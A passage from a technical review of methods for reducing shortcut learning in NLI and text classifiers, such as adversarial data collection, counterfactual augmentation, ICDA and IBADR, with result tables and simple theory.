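| The same, after validation | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

(FEVER is a dataset for checking claims against evidence.) On Wikipedia passages alone, the validated success rate fell further in the third round, to 6.9%. Validation also became more important as the models improved. It removed 38% of the apparent successes in the first round and 51% in each of the next two. This makes sense because a better model makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of its apparent mistakes are bad examples.

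Nie and colleagues switched from BERT to RoBERTa after the first round, so the drop in success after that round doesn't show how much the new data helped. The results for BERT alone are more informative. The table gives its test accuracy in per cent as they added each round's data; guessing would score 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
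| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 |
| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 |

This model's accuracy on the first test set is zero by design, because that set consists of examples it got wrong. Each round's data improved accuracy a lot on the test set from the same round and much less on later ones. For example, the first round's data raised accuracy by 3.7 points on the second test set and by 0.5 on the third. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed.

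Adversarial data improves accuracy even when the training set stays the same size. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, its accuracy on the three adversarial development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, from 26.1% to 42.9%, and from 27.1% to 42.0%.

The evidence that the new data reduced reliance on known shortcuts is weaker. Nie and colleagues also ran stress tests, each aimed at one weakness of NLI models. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. But accuracy barely changed on the negation test (61.9% to 62.2%) and the word-overlap test (67.9% to 67.4%). Nie and colleagues list both among the tests on which their data is particularly useful, but these figures don't support that.

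The new data also contains shortcuts. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the test sets from the three rounds. Adding the premises raised the scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, a gain of only about two points in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a sign of how difficult the test sets are. They also note that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses, such as more negation in contradictions.

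To find out how the writers had fooled the models, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, sorted all 3,200 development examples by the kind of reasoning they required. This took one expert several hundred hours. In one example, the premise describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders* as a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis says *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This was true in 2019, when the writer wrote it, but the model answered "contradiction".

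Numerical reasoning mattered in 40.8% of examples in the first round, 38.5% in the second and 20.3% in the third. The share that depended on basic operations, such as comparison, negation and the use of "and" or "or", rose from 31.4% to 41.2% and then 50.2%. Williams and colleagues suggest that once a model has trained on numerical tricks, those tricks fool it less often and writers turn to others. The improvement on the numerical stress test fits this explanation. However, nearly all of the drop in numerical examples came in the third round, when Nie and colleagues also added fiction, news and other kinds of text, which may contain fewer dates and ages to build tricks on.

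### A randomised test of a single round

Adversarial NLI had writers try to fool a model, but it also differs from SNLI in its longer passages, different writers and different pay. To isolate the effect of the model, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned writers to write questions about a passage either while trying to fool a model or without a model. They ran one round of data collection, then trained models on each kind of data and compared them.

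Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets. But they did worse on most of twelve other question-answering datasets, which is a serious problem if the model is meant to work on inputs in general. They may have done worse because writers concentrate on a narrow range of odd questions that defeat the current model, and these take the place of ordinary questions that the new model also needs.

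Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep only the questions that fooled the model. Training on those questions worked no better than training on a random sample of questions from the same writers, including failed attempts. So any effect the model had seems to have come from how people write when they face a model.

This appears to contradict Nie and colleagues, who found validated, model-fooling examples much more valuable than unvalidated ones. But the unvalidated examples were also more likely to have wrong labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fooling the model. They also measured the benefit on test data that contained only validated, model-fooling examples. The randomised study is better evidence on this point, although it covers a different task and only one round.

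### Twenty rounds on ten passages

One round may be too few. Writers may all find the same few weaknesses in the first round, and the data may become broad only after retraining fixes these and writers have to look for others. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* with 20 rounds of NLI data. To limit the cost, they used only ten passages, from scientific, biographical, historical and narrative texts. They also reduced the labels to two, based on whether the hypothesis definitely follows from the premise.

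They collected data in three ways in parallel, with different workers for each:

- **No model.** Writers made up hypotheses in the ordinary way.
- **Fixed model.** Writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- **Updated model.** Writers started with the same RoBERTa model, but after each round the researchers trained it further on all the data from this condition so far.

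Each condition produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. Writers who tried to fool a model wrote ten hypotheses for one passage and saw its prediction after each, so they could learn how the model behaved.

At least three other workers then labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. Nobody could both write and validate. If all three agreed, the hypothesis stayed in. Otherwise two more people labelled it, and it stayed only if four of the five agreed. Validation removed 30% of the hypotheses in the condition without a model and 37% in the one with an updated model.

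The test set was written without a model, which matters because the earlier gains had mostly appeared on adversarial tests. Three of the researchers wrote 680 examples, and five outside experts on NLI and spurious correlations wrote another 320. Fifteen crowd workers labelled each example, and Wallace and colleagues dropped the 21 that nine or fewer workers labelled correctly. In a further set of labels, individual workers were right 93.2% of the time.

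Over the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the highest accuracy on this test, which agrees with the randomised study. After that, more ordinary data soon brought little further improvement, while more adversarial data continued to help. After 20 rounds, training on the data from the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy. This was 26% fewer errors than training on the ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter.

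Wallace and colleagues compared the final models with McNemar's test, which tests whether chance could explain the imbalance in the examples that only one of two models gets right. The updated-model data beat both the ordinary data ($p<0.01$) and the fixed-model data ($p<0.05$), and the fixed-model data beat the ordinary data ($p<0.05$). The comparison between the updated and fixed models is the most relevant to iterative methods because it shows that retraining between rounds helps beyond the benefit of having a model at all.

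Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value, because ordinary data soon stopped helping.

Part of the advantage is specific to the model that the writers tried to fool. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different language model, on each of the three datasets. Its accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The order is the same, but the updated-model data led to 16% fewer errors than the ordinary data, instead of 26% fewer.

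To explain the results, they measured the diversity of the three datasets and the strength of two known shortcuts. The two rows in italics are baselines that follow from the share of each label in the data.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
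| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| *Accuracy of always answering "does not follow"* | *58.5%* | *56.3%* | *54.6%* |
| Entailments among hypotheses with high word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| *Entailments among all hypotheses* | *41.5%* | *43.7%* | *45.4%* |

The updated-model data is only slightly more varied. Its hypotheses are 20% longer, which may account for the 10% increase in distinct word pairs.

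The effect on word overlap is much clearer. In the ordinary data, a hypothesis that takes more than 90% of its words from the passage is 12.7 points more likely than average to be an entailment. In the updated-model data, the difference is only 1.9 points, so overlap barely predicts the label. The other shortcut, guessing from the hypothesis alone, works nearly as well as before, beating the baseline by 16.9 points in the ordinary data and 15.1 points in the updated-model data. Some of this may not be a shortcut in the usual sense, because each passage has hundreds of hypotheses, and a model can learn from them what the passage says without reading it.

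Because there were only ten passages, the final models had about 700 training examples for each. This approximates, as intended, what would happen if someone collected adversarial data on a much larger scale. The design can show that the early disadvantage of adversarial data need not last, and that ordinary data can stop being useful while there is still a lot to learn.

This result cannot show that the final models would do better on other texts, and the available evidence suggests that they didn't. Wallace and colleagues tested them on HANS and MultiNLI, and all three had about the same accuracy as the model they had started from. Even though word overlap no longer predicted the label in the new data, the models seem to have relied on it as much as before on unfamiliar sentences. The significance tests show that the difference would probably hold for other questions about these ten passages,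 but not whether it would hold for other passages or another group of writers.

### Why more rounds may stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied the same kind of loop mathematically. They assume that writers can find all of a model's errors and sample from them evenly. Each new training set combines, in equal parts, the original data and the errors of each earlier model. They also assume that training always reaches an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the current mix. The final prediction is a majority vote of all the models.

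Three rounds are enough for a large improvement. If the original data is representative, the argument goes roughly as follows:

- The first model is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of the data.
- The second model trains on a mix that is half original data and half errors of the first model. An error of $\epsilon$ on the whole mix means at most $2\epsilon$ on either half. So it is wrong on at most $2\epsilon$ of the original data, and both models are wrong together on at most $\epsilon\cdot2\epsilon=2\epsilon^2$.
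- The third model trains on three equal parts and is wrong on at most $3\epsilon$ of each. It therefore shares at most $3\epsilon^2$ of errors with the first model and $2\epsilon\cdot3\epsilon=6\epsilon^2$ with the second.

The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most $11\epsilon^2$ of the data, or 0.11% for $\epsilon=1\%$.

After that, progress can stall. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any way of mixing the data, in some cases the vote's error rate is still at least $\epsilon^2/8$. With more rounds, each earlier set of errors makes up a smaller share of the mix, and later models can lose what earlier ones had learned.

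This is a worst-case result, and the floor is only about 0.03% even for $\epsilon=5\%$, so it can't explain why the best model in the 20-round study still got 15.6% of the test examples wrong. The simulations by Shirali and colleagues are more relevant in practice. They replaced the writers with a program that gives more weight to misclassified examples in CIFAR-10 and SNLI, and used only examples that a single model could classify perfectly. The error of the vote still levelled off above zero.

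Wrong labels make matters worse, because a writer who looks for the model's errors will keep finding mislabeled examples. Suppose 2% of the examples in a two-label task have random labels, and the model is wrong on half of these and on 1% of the rest. Then about half of its apparent errors are examples with random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that when random labels are more common than the training error $\epsilon$, they can make up a substantial share of the training mix. Strict validation, like the four-out-of-five rule in the 20-round study, is therefore more important here than in ordinary data collection.

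### Programs that imitate the writers

Since human writers are expensive, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained the language model T5 on the first round of Adversarial NLI to produce more examples like the human-written ones. T5 is about as capable as the BERT classifier they wanted to improve, so any gain would come from the imitation and not from the knowledge of a stronger model.

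The first method, *direct imitation*, trains T5 to write a hypothesis when given a premise and a label. The second, *imitation with controlled exploration*, adds a small classifier that reads T5's internal activations as T5 writes. Before each new word, the method adjusts the activations so that the sentence better fits the intended label. In practice, it mostly recombines phrases from human examples. One human-written hypothesis was that the population of Nassau County had increased from 2010 to 2016, and another mentioned the Crystal Mountain Resort. The method produced a sentence about the population of Crystal Mountain increasing from 2010 to 2016.

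The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on the three test sets. BERT's training data included no human-written examples from the second or third round.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and human examples from round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| + word substitutions (TextFooler) | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| + direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| + imitation with controlled exploration | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

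TextFooler, a popular attack program that replaces important words with similar ones, mostly did harm. Both kinds of imitation helped, by up to 11 points on the test sets from the later rounds. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, a second round of 45,000 human examples had brought BERT to 45.2% and 33.4% on those test sets. Imitating old examples therefore worked better on the third round than collecting new ones.

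This result may not mean that BERT learned to do NLI. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 generated examples per method and found that only 39% of those from direct imitation had the right label, compared with 78% for controlled exploration and 51% for TextFooler. Guessing would give 33%, so the direct imitation examples taught the model surprisingly much for data with almost random labels. BERT may have learned which phrasings go with which label in this kind of data. The model that saw only hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the same test sets after training on all three rounds, so a score of about 40% doesn't show that BERT was comparing the two sentences.

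Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI also fell. The later rounds were existing data written to fool other models, so it is unknown how well the improved BERT would do on examples written to fool it. In a second experiment, on detecting hate speech, the gains on later rounds were about as large as the variation between runs.

The method still needs a fair number of human examples to imitate. Direct imitation began to help on later rounds with around 1,000 examples, but with a few hundred it was no better than using no generated data.

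### Language models as writers

More recent work replaces the human writers with language models, which may not be as good at finding weaknesses. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a preregistered comparison, people and language models rewrote statements to mislead a text classifier. The human rewrites reduced the classifier's AUC to 0.59 and the machine rewrites to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two classes. People needed 46% more attempts to reach their best result. The comparison didn't test the rewrites as training data, and examples that fool a model don't always improve it when used for training. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled BERT at least 94% of the time, but training on its output didn't help.

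Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, automated the whole loop for NLI. A language model receives a premise, a label and a few similar examples from SNLI, and writes a new hypothesis. If the hypothesis fools the current classifier, three other language models label it, and it enters the training set only if all three agree with the intended label. Each way of choosing the similar examples produced about 30,000 candidates, of which roughly 6,000 to 6,600 survived. Stricter validation gave better results despite leaving less data. Accuracy on SNLI was 91.0% with the 16,147 examples kept by one validating model and 92.1% with the 6,438 kept by three.

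In VAULT's best setting, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. The Adversarial NLI result is hard to interpret because the starting model, a small RoBERTa trained on SNLI, scored 75.0% before any adversarial training. A larger RoBERTa trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31.1% in the original Adversarial NLI experiments, so the two papers almost certainly didn't measure the same thing. VAULT is also designed to run for several rounds, but its main results compare different mixtures of old and new data and don't show what a second or third round adds.

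*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tries to improve the selection rule. It sorts the validated failures into clusters, such as errors with negation or with numbers. A small network then chooses which clusters to train on, and learns from how much each choice improves accuracy on validation data, with penalties for forgetting and for using a lot of data. This would address a weakness of the basic method, which treats all failures as equally useful. However, the main NLI results are identical to VAULT's in every cell, so they provide no evidence that the new selection rule helps.

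## Rewriting text so that the shortcut no longer matches the label

Editing existing text can also produce counterexamples to a shortcut, a method called *counterfactual augmentation*. The editor changes only the words that decide the label, so that a different label applies.

*Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) illustrates this with a short beer review. The task is to predict the reviewer's rating of the smell.

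- Original, with a positive label: "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific."
- Edited copy, with a negative label: "This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific."

Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so in ordinary reviews the taste is a shortcut. In this pair, the sentence about taste appears once with each label and no longer predicts the smell rating, while the sentence about smell predicts it as well as before. If every review gets an edited copy, the same goes for everything the editor left alone, including the name of the beer and the style of writing. The editor needs to know which words decide the label, but not what the shortcut is. (The same idea works for images, where the edit usually changes the background instead.)

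### People as editors

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers edited about 2,500 film reviews. They had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the wildest, and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Other workers edited 2,500 SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. An edit took four to five minutes, and the collection cost about $10,800.

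The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original test reviews and on their edited copies. The linear classifier only weighs individual words.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edited copies | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

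When trained only on the original reviews, the linear classifier did little better than guessing on the edited ones. It had learned, for example, to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers who edited the reviews had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words appear equally often with both labels in the combined data, and a classifier trained on that data no longer gives them weight.

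The same workers edited the training and test reviews, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how these workers edit. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. With a single round of editing, training BERT on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

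The edits to SNLI also weakened a known shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. A small network that saw only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that were mostly edited. Always giving the most common answer would score 34.7%.

### Why edits can fail or do harm

For natural language inference, however, the edited data did not lead to better models. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman compared RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained on edited data did no better on MNLI, which contains many other kinds of text. On a test of the negation shortcut, it did worse than both the model trained on ordinary pairs and one trained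 on only the 1,700 original pairs. Edited copies repeat most of their source, so they add less variety. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, propose a deeper explanation, which is that training on a pair of copies teaches a model that whatever changed is relevant and whatever stayed the same is not. This is right for shortcuts but wrong for any core feature the editor left unchanged. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis says the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make the hypothesis false. The word "two" now appears with both labels and so seems irrelevant, although changing it to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false.

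They analyse this for linear regression, with core features and a shortcut that predict the training labels equally strongly. Let $a$ be the share of the core signal that the edits cover. The error is the mean squared difference from the predictions of a model that ignores the shortcut and uses all the core features, measured on data where the shortcut is random. Under these assumptions it works out as

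$$\text{without edits: } \frac16,\qquad \text{with partial edits: } \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

The model trained with partial edits ignores the shortcut, but it also ignores the core features that nobody edited. It does worse than the model without edits if $a$ is below one half. (Joshi and He's own proposition puts this threshold higher, at 0.767.)

To test the idea on real data, they sorted the workers' SNLI edits by type, trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on all types. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

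| Training data | Word replaced | Word inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

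Training on examples with inserted words raised accuracy on that type of change by 4.4 points but lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14 points. Training on examples with replaced phrases did less harm, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with the others.

Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed. Collecting more edits from the same source did not raise it. With more than about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results than edited data, which suggests that workers keep making the same few types of edit.

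Careless editing can strengthen a shortcut. After the workers' edits to SNLI, an even larger share of the hypotheses with a negation were contradictions. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

### Language models as editors

One way around these problems is to find the shortcuts first and have a language model write edits against them. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scores every two-word phrase $w$ in the SNLI hypotheses by its link to a label $l$:

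$$\log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

The top phrase for contradictions is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. A language model then edits the premise so that the same hypothesis gets a different label. For example, when the hypothesis was that the boys are outside, the model changed the premise to put two boys on a trampoline indoors. Each phrase in the hypothesis therefore occurs equally often with the old label and a new one.

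After training on 14,631 such edits, their originals and a changing sample of other SNLI examples, a small network classified both the original and the edit correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the test pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other data.

Counting phrases also shows only which shortcuts the data contains, not which ones a model uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests this with the opposite kind of edit, which removes the suspected shortcut and keeps the label. If the model then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was relying on the shortcut. The test confirmed nine of ten suspected shortcuts for BERT trained on MNLI, but only six for RoBERTa.

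Other methods do not require edits to be small. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that freer rewrites sometimes improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) breaks a text into short statements, changes those that decide the label, shuffles or drops some of the others, and has a language model write a new text from the result. It trains several classifiers and uses a majority vote to decide which words matter, treating words that only a minority mark as important as possible shortcuts. This rule would fail for a shortcut that most models learn, such as negation in natural language inference, because the vote would count it as a core feature.

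Another option is to edit the inputs when the model is in use instead of retraining it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that makes a copy of each input for every value of a known shortcut and averages the model's predictions across the copies.

### Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation

Without human editors or a list of shortcuts, a program has to find the words that determine the label itself. But if it learns from biased data, it will sometimes pick the shortcut and edit the wrong part of the text. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (ICDA; Plyler and Chi, 2025) addresses this by repeating the search and the edits. Even a poor first set of edits may slightly weaken the correlation between the shortcut and the label, which makes the right words easier to find in the next round.

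ICDA works on whole sentences:

1. Train two networks together. The *selector* picks one sentence from each review, and the classifier predicts the label from that sentence alone.
2. Run both networks on the original reviews and sort the selected sentences by label.
3. For each label, keep only sentences that led to a correct prediction, and of these only the 10% with the most confident predictions.
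4. Make a copy of each review in which a random sentence from the other label's collection replaces the selected one, and flip the label.
5. Train a new selector and classifier on a mix of original and edited reviews, with the total kept at the size of the original dataset.
6. Return to step 2 with the new networks.

The selector learns to pick the sentence that most reduces uncertainty about the label, which is the one with the highest *mutual information* with it. Each round edits the original reviews afresh, so bad edits from earlier rounds don't accumulate. An earlier, one-round version by Plyler and colleagues trained language models to write the replacement text. Swapping existing sentences takes much less computation because it avoids training new language models in every round.

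In each round, Plyler and Chi train three selectors from different random starting points and, once editing has begun, a fourth that continues training from the previous round's selector. They choose the one with the lowest validation loss, favouring selectors whose choices are stabilising from round to round. The process stops when they choose the fourth selector and the additional training has not improved it. In all their experiments, this happened within five rounds.

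They also had to prevent the selector from revealing the label through the position of the sentence it picked. It could learn to pick the first sentence of every positive review and a later one from every negative review. The classifier could then predict the label from the sentence's position, whatever the sentence was about. This happened in most cases, so they discarded any version of the selector that picked from clearly different positions for the two labels.

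The 10% rule in step 3 makes the selector's mistakes less harmful. Suppose the selector wrongly picks "It tastes fantastic" from a positive review that also praises the smell. If the replacement is "It tastes terrible", the new negative label matches the taste but not the smell, which strengthens the shortcut. If the replacement is "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself, but the shortcut is gone and one of the sentences about smell fits the new label. Replacements about the right aspect therefore help even when the selected sentence is about the wrong one, and sentences that led to confident, correct predictions are more likely to provide them. Plyler and Chi settled on 10% after a small experiment in which the selector failed to learn from edited data without such a filter.

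### Why the process can converge

Let $\alpha$ be the selector's error rate, the share of reviews in which it picks the shortcut instead of the core feature. The theory reduces a review to two signals, each of which is either positive or negative. The core signal agrees with the label with probability $p_1$ and the shortcut with probability $p_2$. Half the labels are positive. Plyler and Chi assume that the replacement sentences are about the wrong aspect at the same rate $\alpha$. In the augmented data, the probabilities are then

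$$p_1'=(1-\alpha)\,p_1+\alpha\cdot\tfrac12,\qquad p_2'=\alpha\,p_2+(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12.$$

When the error rate is low, the core signal stays nearly intact and the shortcut's agreement with the label moves towards one half, where it no longer helps predict the label. As the error rate rises, the core signal weakens and the shortcut remains more predictive.

The next selector picks whichever signal agrees with the label more often across $n$ examples. The further $p_1'$ is above $p_2'$, the less often it picks the wrong signal. The error rate in one round therefore determines the error rate in the next.

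In Plyler and Chi's example, $p_1=0.90$, $p_2=0.85$ and $n=35$. With so few examples, the shortcut often looks better by chance, so the first selector picks it 27% of the time. The later error rates in the table follow from the same formulas if the two signals' errors are independent.

| | Core signal agrees with label | Shortcut agrees with label | Error rate of a selector trained on this data |
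|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90% | 85% | 27% |
| After one round of edits | 79% | 59% | about 3.5% |
| After two rounds | 89% | 51% | below 0.1% |

The first round of edits makes both signals less reliable, but it affects the shortcut much more, so the gap between them grows from 5 to 20 points. The next selector makes far fewer mistakes, and its edits barely change the core signal. Plyler and Chi prove that, under suitable conditions, the error rate falls towards the rate the selector would have if the shortcut carried no information.

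One condition is that the selector's error rate $\alpha$ starts below a threshold, which is about 55% in this example. If $\alpha$ is about 53%, the two signals are equally reliable after editing, so the next selector has to guess and the error rate falls slightly, to 50%. If the error rate started at 70%, it would rise to about 87% and then 99%, because each round of edits would remove more of the core signal and leave more of the shortcut.

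The other condition is that $n$ is large enough. With too few examples, the selector can't use the larger gap, and the error rate stays above the floor.

This argument holds only if the core signal is more informative than the shortcut, because ICDA finds the most informative sentence. If the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and the core signal 85%, the first selector would pick the shortcut in 73% of cases, and the same process would remove the core signal instead. Many of the shortcuts in the earlier sections are as strong as the core feature or easier to learn, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that it had converged on the wrong signal.

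### Results of ICDA

Plyler and Chi tested ICDA on three sets of beer reviews and three sets of hotel reviews, each with ratings for one aspect, and on two sets of reviews written by a language model. They measured *rationale precision*, the percentage of selected sentences that people had marked as about the right aspect. For the two sets written by a language model, keywords such as "connect" or "flavor" replaced human judgement. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

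| | Standard selection | One round of edits | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5 ± 21.3 | 62.9 ± 23.1 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer: smell | 56.0 ± 10.8 | 77.8 ± 11.9 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer: palate | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
| Hotel: location | 71.0 ± 4.1 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel: service | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 70.0 ± 5.4 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 53.9 ± 15.7 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |
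| Headphones: connectivity | 50.3 ± 8.9 | 57.9 ± 7.6 | 63.2 ± 5.2 |
| Restaurant: food | 54.6 ± 5.0 | 51.5 ± 11.7 | 57.4 ± 17.2 |

Averaged over the eight datasets, the first round of edits raised precision by 7.3 points and later rounds added another 6.6. Because the three columns come from successive stages of the same runs, this is one of the more direct tests in this literature of whether repeating the edits helps. Mean precision rose in the later rounds on every dataset, but with three runs each, most of the individual differences could be chance.

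For smell and location, precision rose and the runs ended close together. For cleanliness, the average barely changed, but the standard deviation grew from 2.7 to 17.1 points, so some runs must have improved while others got worse. Palate and food show a similar spread. A threshold would produce this pattern, since runs that start on different sides of it would move apart. In the restaurant reviews, two of the three runs settled on food and the third on another aspect. There, at least, whether a run succeeded is partly a matter of definition, because Plyler and Chi had not decided in advance which aspect should determine the label.

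Their theory leaves out this variation between runs, since it treats each round's error rate as determined by the previous round's. They also report only which sentences the selector picked. A classifier that reads the right sentence should do better on reviews of beers that smell good and taste bad, but they did not measure accuracy on those reviews.

### IBADR: generating new examples with little bias

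ICDA needs texts in which a single sentence decides the label. In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so there is often no such sentence to swap. *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generates entirely new examples instead. Like ICDA, it doesn't need a list of shortcuts.

It starts with a *shallow model*, a language model (GPT-2 Large) trained on only 2,000 random examples. With so little training, the model mostly learns shortcuts. If it gives an example's correct label a high probability, the example probably contains a shortcut that predicts the label. Wang and colleagues use this probability as the example's *bias degree*. A hypothesis containing "nobody" would get a high bias degree if it contradicts its premise and a low one if it follows from its premise.

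Each round then has five steps:

1. Score all examples in the pool, which at first is just the training set. Sort them by bias degree and divide them into five equal groups, from level 1 (least biased) to level 5.
2. Train a second copy of GPT-2 Large, the generator, to write an example when given a bias level and a label.
3. Generate 200,000 new examples with random labels and a low bias level.
4. Discard those whose label a model considers too unlikely, and add the rest to the pool.
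5. Update the shallow model with 2,000 random examples from the enlarged pool.

Wang and colleagues ran five rounds, which increased MNLI from 393,000 examples to about a million, and then trained the final classifier on all of these examples.

In step 3, Wang and colleagues choose at random between levels 1 and 2. When they always asked for level 1, the new examples were too similar. The shallow model kept giving its lowest scores to a few patterns, such as a premise that negates the hypothesis by inserting "not", so the generator learned to associate level 1 with these patterns and produced more of them. As a result, the new data covered few shortcuts. Updating the shallow model also helps keep the examples varied, because once a pattern is common in the pool, the shallow model learns it and stops scoring it as unbiased.

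They tested the method with BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. For each dataset, they also used tests in which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test | BERT | BERT with IBADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| MNLI | HANS | 61.2 | 71.7 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| SNLI | Scramble Test | 72.7 | 92.3 |
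| FEVER | FEVER | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.8 | 72.6 |

On the four shortcut tests, the results were 1.1 to 4.4 points above the best earlier method, and accuracy on the ordinary tests rose or barely changed. The human edits of SNLI, by contrast, were no better than ordinary data on new text and made the negation shortcut worse. On a separate collection of tests for seven kinds of weakness, average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 76.4%, so the benefit wasn't limited to one shortcut.

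Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on HANS.

| Version | HANS |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.7% |
| Always asks for the lowest bias level | 69.5% |
| Never updates the shallow model | 68.9% |
| Both of these changes | 67.8% |
| Uses only the generator from the first round | 67.0% |
| No bias levels | 63.1% |
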